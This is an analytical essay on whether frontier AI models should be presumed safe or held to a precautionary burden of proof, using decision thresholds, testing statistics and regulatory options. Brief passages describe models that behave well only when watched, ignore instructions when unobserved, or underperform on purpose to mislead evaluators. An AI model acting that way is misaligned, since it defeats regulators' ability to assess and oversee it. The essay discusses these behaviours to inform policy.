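The economic objection is Peltzman's argument on a larger scale. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a drug hurts the patients who need it, while delaying a frontier model could hold back medicine, fraud detection and much else at once. But the delays would probably be much shorter. Drug trials take years largely because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, whereas the NSA would have at most 60 days. Because a new model comes out every two or three months, 60 days is still a serious delay, and the review would produce much weaker evidence than a drug trial does.

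*Out of Control* also warns that start-ups, universities and open-source developers, unlike big companies, can't pay for lawyers or wait out delays. An exemption like the one Hassabis proposes would address most of this concern, as long as it didn't cover small companies with dangerous models.

The objection about standards is harder to answer. The Cato Institute complained in July that the government had held back Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without anyone knowing what made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* had predicted in June that, without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. Instead, they allowed both models out within weeks but still published no standard. This is arguably worse for the public than the failure the essay predicted, because people learned neither why the models had been too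 risky in June nor what had changed by July. A drug company whose application fails at least knows it had to show that the drug was safe and effective.

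## Should a model be presumed safe until shown dangerous?

A published standard would have helped with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but officials will often face evidence that doesn't establish whether a model is safe or dangerous. In those cases, the developer may release the model if the default is a presumption of safety, but must wait if the default is a precautionary burden.

The precautionary burden derives from the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental protection. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaiian bill under which the principle "requires the government to take preventive action in the face of uncertainty" and makes innovators show that their work does no harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) raises the question of whether the principle requires governments to act against an uncertain but irreversible danger or,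 in a weaker form, only justifies such action.

### The case for presuming safety

Adam Thierer, a technology researcher at the R Street Institute, has long argued for what he calls permissionless innovation. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), he compares this approach to a green light and precaution to a red one. In his R Street study, *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, he says that precaution treats new algorithms as guilty until proven innocent, and he credits permissionless innovation with making American technology companies world leaders.

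Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's position as enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as voluntary standards. Thierer also told the interviewer Jared Meyer that the default should give way when somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and his example involved a new drug.

One reason for this default is that withholding a safe model does harm too. Ross Marchand, who runs a taxpayers' group, warns in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* that officials could refuse services that could save many patients on a hunch that they might later give bad information. Withholding a model can also mean losing safety benefits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require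 Extraordinary Government Intervention* that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of cyber defence.

Developers also can't prove that a model has no dangerous capabilities. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), a California bill of that year would have required them to provide a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". No amount of testing can establish this, because a model can pass a thousand tests and fail the next, and someone may always find a cleverer prompt. A developer can't examine every use of a model that has a million uses either.

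In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that precaution suits AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. When the internet brought computer worms, and teenagers could take down large shopping sites, defenders responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition to the internet hurt people, and they don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth. They would prepare by investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology and helping hospitals find their own security flaws.

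Finally, a precautionary burden could entrench the companies that can afford to meet it. If only a few developers remain, many products will rely on the same model and share its flaws, and only those developers' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warns that even a voluntary review could favour incumbents and might turn into "a de facto gatekeeping regime".

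Narayanan and Kapoor are less absolute than Thierer. They support transparency rules and audits, and they think testing before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare. But they argue that a government needs a stronger justification to restrict something before it has done demonstrable harm, especially when less restrictive measures would work. They also think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, if half the experts think a danger is fanciful, a ban based on it will look illegitimate to everyone who agrees with those experts.

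### The case for a precautionary burden

Society can learn from using AI models only if it survives its mistakes and can correct them. It recovered from the computer worms of the early internet but might not recover from an engineered pandemic, and nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped write the EU's Code of Practice, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that developers must demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy.

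Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar demand in Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*. He says convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and calls such a process "the very least we should have for AI".

The old American chemicals law showed that a regulator required to prove danger may never get the evidence, because the company holds most of it. If the developer has to prove safety instead, it only needs to produce evidence it already has or could obtain. *Taking control* (2023) therefore proposes prohibiting AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety.

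Weak tests make a clean result less reassuring, which weakens the case for presuming a model safe, although they also make it harder for a developer to prove safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites the physicist Richard Feynman's comments on the Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals of the space shuttle's rockets on earlier flights, and the shuttle had come back each time. Feynman argued that those safe returns did not guarantee that later flights would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage.

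Under their proposal, a regulator would set a maximum risk for each kind of harm, and the developer would have to show that the risk stayed below that limit. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. American nuclear regulators already use numbers of this kind, requiring developers to show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

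A model may behave well only when it thinks somebody is watching, so Wasil and colleagues also want evidence from the model's internal workings and its training. They suggest a way to check how well a developer's tools for reading a model's internals work. Somebody trains, say, 100 models that give the same answers in a test, but an unknown number of them would ignore instructions if they inferred that the evaluator wasn't paying attention. The developer then has to identify those models without relying on what they write.

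In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no research on models' internals that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They called the field young and left such findings to future work. Thierer could fairly reply that imposing a burden of proof nobody knows how to meet amounts to a ban.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a principle forbidding any step that might cause serious harm also forbids many precautions, because they might cause serious harm too. Releasing a model that finds software flaws could help someone attack a hospital, but withholding it could leave the hospital with a flaw that the model would have found. Taken literally, the principle forbids both choices. It seems to give clear advice only because people consider just one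 of the two dangers.

One reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein accepts a version of this. Another is to compare releasing a model with withholding it and ask which mistake is easier to undo. A developer that withholds a model can release it later, but it can't take back published weights. This usually favours waiting, though delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if a patient dies whom the model could have helped save.

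A third reply is that a burden of proof determines who must provide the evidence. It doesn't forbid risk, since a developer who meets the burden can go ahead. This reply holds only if the evidence is obtainable.

Defenders of precaution also complain about how their opponents argue. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes a white paper in which Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir say that some policymakers present precaution as little better than luddism to advance a libertarian agenda. They may be right about the motives, but Sunstein's argument doesn't depend on them.

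I think Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that tolerates no risk. Bengio's essay for Transformer, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), contains the statement "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", though he may be quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman. As a legal standard, this would rule out every model with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. A workable burden of proof needs a risk limit above zero, and somebody has to set it.

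### A rule for deciding

The limit depends on how bad the two mistakes are. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, C the loss from withholding a safe one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous, given the evidence so far. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

If the developer releases the model, the expected cost is *p* × L. If it withholds the model, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C. Withholding is the better choice when the first number is larger, which happens when

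*p* > C / (C + L)

If releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one are equally bad, the developer should withhold the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls as releasing a dangerous model becomes worse relative to withholding a safe one.

The same rule explains why courts presume defendants innocent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, C is ten times L, and a court should convict only when it is at least 91 per cent sure. So Thierer's comparison with a criminal trial holds only if wrongly withholding a model is much worse than releasing a dangerous one. That is plausible for a model that sorts photographs, but much less plausible for one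 that might help somebody make a virus.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous and that tests wrongly flag 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 500 are dangerous and 9,500 are safe. The tests clear 8,550 of the safe models.

A weak test, perhaps a week in a chat window, catches 60 per cent of the dangerous models and misses the other 200. Of the 8,750 models it clears, 200 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 5 to 2.3 per cent. A better test, which gives evaluators plenty of time and a model with reduced safeguards, catches 95 per cent of the dangerous models and misses only 25, so a clean result lowers the probability to 0.3 per cent.

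If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 per cent. The developer can release a model that passes the better test, but the weak test is useless here because the developer should withhold the model whatever the result. If only weak tests were available, a precautionary burden would amount to a ban, and the developer would have to give evaluators deeper access before it could sell the model.

If L is only 9 times C, the threshold is 10 per cent. The probability that the model is dangerous starts at 5 per cent, so the developer may release it without any test. Even the weak test might still be worth running, because an alarm would raise the probability to 24 per cent and reverse the decision.

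Suppose a regulator set a very strict limit, allowing release only if the probability that a model was dangerous was below 1 in 100,000, a figure borrowed from Wasil and colleagues. With the same starting numbers, a clean result would be enough only if the test missed fewer than about 1 in 5,800 dangerous models. Checking that would require thousands of models already known to be dangerous. A developer could meet such a limit only with other kinds of evidence, such as a real understanding of how the model works.

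### Probability, stakes or access?

Two people can apply the same rule and still disagree about a release. The table adds two more invented starting points to the example.

| Probability of danger before testing | After a clean weak test | After a clean better test | Decision if L = 9C (threshold 10%) | Decision if L = 99C (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | May release without a test | May release without a test |
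| 5% | 2.3% | 0.3% | May release without a test | Needs the better test |
| 30% | 16% | 2.3% | Needs the better test | Withhold, even after the better test |

People who disagree about probability will use different rows. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within 2 to 10 years, and says in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this is its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. If the group is right, models may soon belong in the bottom row. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades doesn't settle which row to use, because he calls it personal and it concerns AI in general, not one model.

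Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimating *p* at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but nobody has either basis for AI catastrophes. Forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know *p*, but a regulator still has to decide whether to allow a release. If it lets a developer release an untested model when L is 99 times C, it is acting as if the probability of danger were below 1 per cent, and it should be willing to defend that assumption.

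People who disagree about the stakes end up in different columns. Counting Marchand's patients makes C larger, and counting Bengio's irreversible catastrophes makes L larger. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many patients a model would help, and partly about values, such as how much weight to give people who aren't born yet. More testing of the model won't resolve the disagreement about values.

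The rule also leaves open whether to assess dangers separately or together. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks tend to treat each risk separately and seldom explain how to combine them. A model with a 0.9 per cent chance of being dangerous in each of four independent ways would pass a 1 per cent limit on each, although its chance of being dangerous in at least one way is about 3.5 per cent.

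Disagreements about access are easier to resolve. In the middle row, with high stakes, people could agree on every number and still argue about whether to release the model, because they disagree about what the testers could see. A developer can settle that argument by letting the testers see more, without persuading anyone to change their values or forecasts.

### When silence counts against the developer

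Requiring developers to prove their models safe can also bring out evidence that no regulator knew to ask for. Suppose five developers have each tested a model thoroughly. The regulator knows that the results put the probability of danger at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent, but not which developer got which result.

If no developer publishes its result, the regulator treats each model as average, at 3 per cent. The developers at 1 and 2 per cent do better by publishing. The remaining three then average 4 per cent, so the one at 3 per cent publishes too. The last two average 4.5 per cent, so the developer at 4 per cent publishes, and the regulator can infer that the last result is 5 per cent. Economists call this unravelling. It never starts under a presumption of safety, because a developer can release its model without publishing the result.

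The argument needs several conditions that frontier AI often doesn't meet.

A regulator can count hidden test results against a developer only if it knows they exist. If only hidden results count, the developer can avoid the penalty by not testing. Under the old law, American chemical makers had good reason not to test their products. To remedy this, the regulator can count missing tests against the developer as well as hidden results.

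Outsiders must also be able to check what the developer discloses. A developer could run the weak test three times and publish only a clean result. If the runs were independent, a dangerous model would have a 78 per cent chance of passing at least once. Evaluators can prevent this by asking for a list of every test before the results come in, or by running the tests themselves.

A developer whose model is safe may still have a good reason to withhold evidence, such as protecting trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. In those cases, a regulator can infer little about the danger from the developer's silence. Showing the evidence to an evaluator with security clearance solves much of this problem, as long as she can tell the regulator what she concluded.

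The developer may also not know the truth about its model. If the model underperforms on purpose, the developer can disclose everything it has and still mislead the regulator. Silence must also have consequences for the developer. A developer that publishes its weights from a country with no such rule loses nothing by ignoring a foreign regulator's suspicions.

### What unbound rivals do to the rule

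Suppose an unregulated developer is about to publish a model that can do the same harm. Withholding the first model might then prevent only a tenth of the damage, so L falls from 99C to 9.9C and the threshold rises from 1 to about 9 per cent. A developer could then release a model with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous without testing it. This is the best version of the companies' argument that one company achieves nothing by stopping if others continue. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier lends it some support.

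But the rival's model also provides most of the benefits that the public would otherwise have lost. If C falls by nine-tenths too, the threshold returns to 1 per cent. Rivals therefore weaken the case for waiting only if they replace a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That can happen, for example, if attackers switch to the open model faster than hospitals do.

The company weighs delay differently than the public does, because what it loses by waiting doesn't shrink when customers go elsewhere. It may want to race even when the public would gain nothing. Bengio told the Security Council that the race results from the companies' own choices and that they could slow down, though he added that nobody should count on them to do so.

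### Rules in between

Governments don't have to pick one default for every model.

Under the rule, **the burden rises with capability**, since a more capable model can usually do more harm and a larger L means a lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would partly adopt this approach. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would set duties according to what a system can do. Developers of frontier models would have to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification, while companies that only use other people's models would have the lightest duties.

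The bill requires developers to produce more evidence but doesn't make them prove safety. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports, so the government would still have to find the danger. Even so, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft bill weaker than this one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

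Such a rule also needs a way to measure capability. If it relies on test scores, a model that scores below its true ability gets the lighter burden. Computing power is harder to disguise, but it becomes a worse guide as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. If the rule doesn't bind open-weight developers, it mostly delays the leading models for the months that open-weight models need to catch up. That delay is valuable only if somebody uses it, for example to fix the flaws that the new models can find.

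**Staged release** gives a model to a few customers first and to more people if nothing goes wrong. Ziosi and colleagues mention several ways to do it, including gradual release and access through the developer's own servers. It offers some of the learning that Thierer wants, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, while the developer can still withdraw the model. Customers also run the model far more times than a tester can afford to, so rare failures that cause only survivable harm have a good chance of being found.

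The early customers are usually vetted, however, and a bank checking its own network won't behave like a criminal. A first month without incidents is therefore decent evidence about accidents but poor evidence about misuse. The schools and small hospitals that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about may also be the last to get a tool that could protect them. If a rival publishes a comparable open model in the second month of a six-month programme, most of the remaining four months will only delay defenders, so the timetable should be adjustable. An open-weight developer can't usefully stage the release of its weights, though it can offer the model on its own servers first.

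**Comparison with models already available** measures how much danger a new model adds, which researchers call marginal risk. If anyone can already download a model that explains an attack, a second one that explains it equally well may add little danger. The EU's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is based on this reasoning, and Anthropic used it to defend Fable 5.

This rule is the most vulnerable to developers who aren't bound by it. One careless open-weight release could lower the standard for every company, because each could then say that its own model adds no new risk. Small increases can also compound. If each model is allowed to be 20 per cent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about six times as risky as the model they started from. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline at one carefully tested model, but it then has to decide whether to keep holding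 its own companies to that baseline after a more dangerous model appears elsewhere. I think it should at least check that attackers can use the more dangerous model, since a model can match another's test scores and still be harder to run.

**Liability after harm** lets developers release what they like and makes them pay for any damage. In principle this gives them the right incentive without requiring officials to estimate *p*. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than precaution does, but they note that the cause of harm can be hard to establish and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

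It also fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, argues that insurance and compensation funds assume money can repair the harm afterwards. In the invented example where L is 99 times C, a company that could pay for only a tenth of the damage would act as if the threshold were about 9 per cent, and would release the model untested. It would run a test only if it expected to pay for at least a fifth of the damage, and would stop relying on a clean result from the weak test only if it expected to pay for at least about 43 per cent.

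Bengio would require liability insurance as well as licences. An insurer that might have to pay would want evidence before the release, so insurance could bring back some of the burden of proving safety without a government having to run it. But insurers price risks from past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. A country can enforce liability against a foreign rival that has customers or property there, but it can't do much about someone who downloads open weights, removes the safeguards and publishes the result under a false name.
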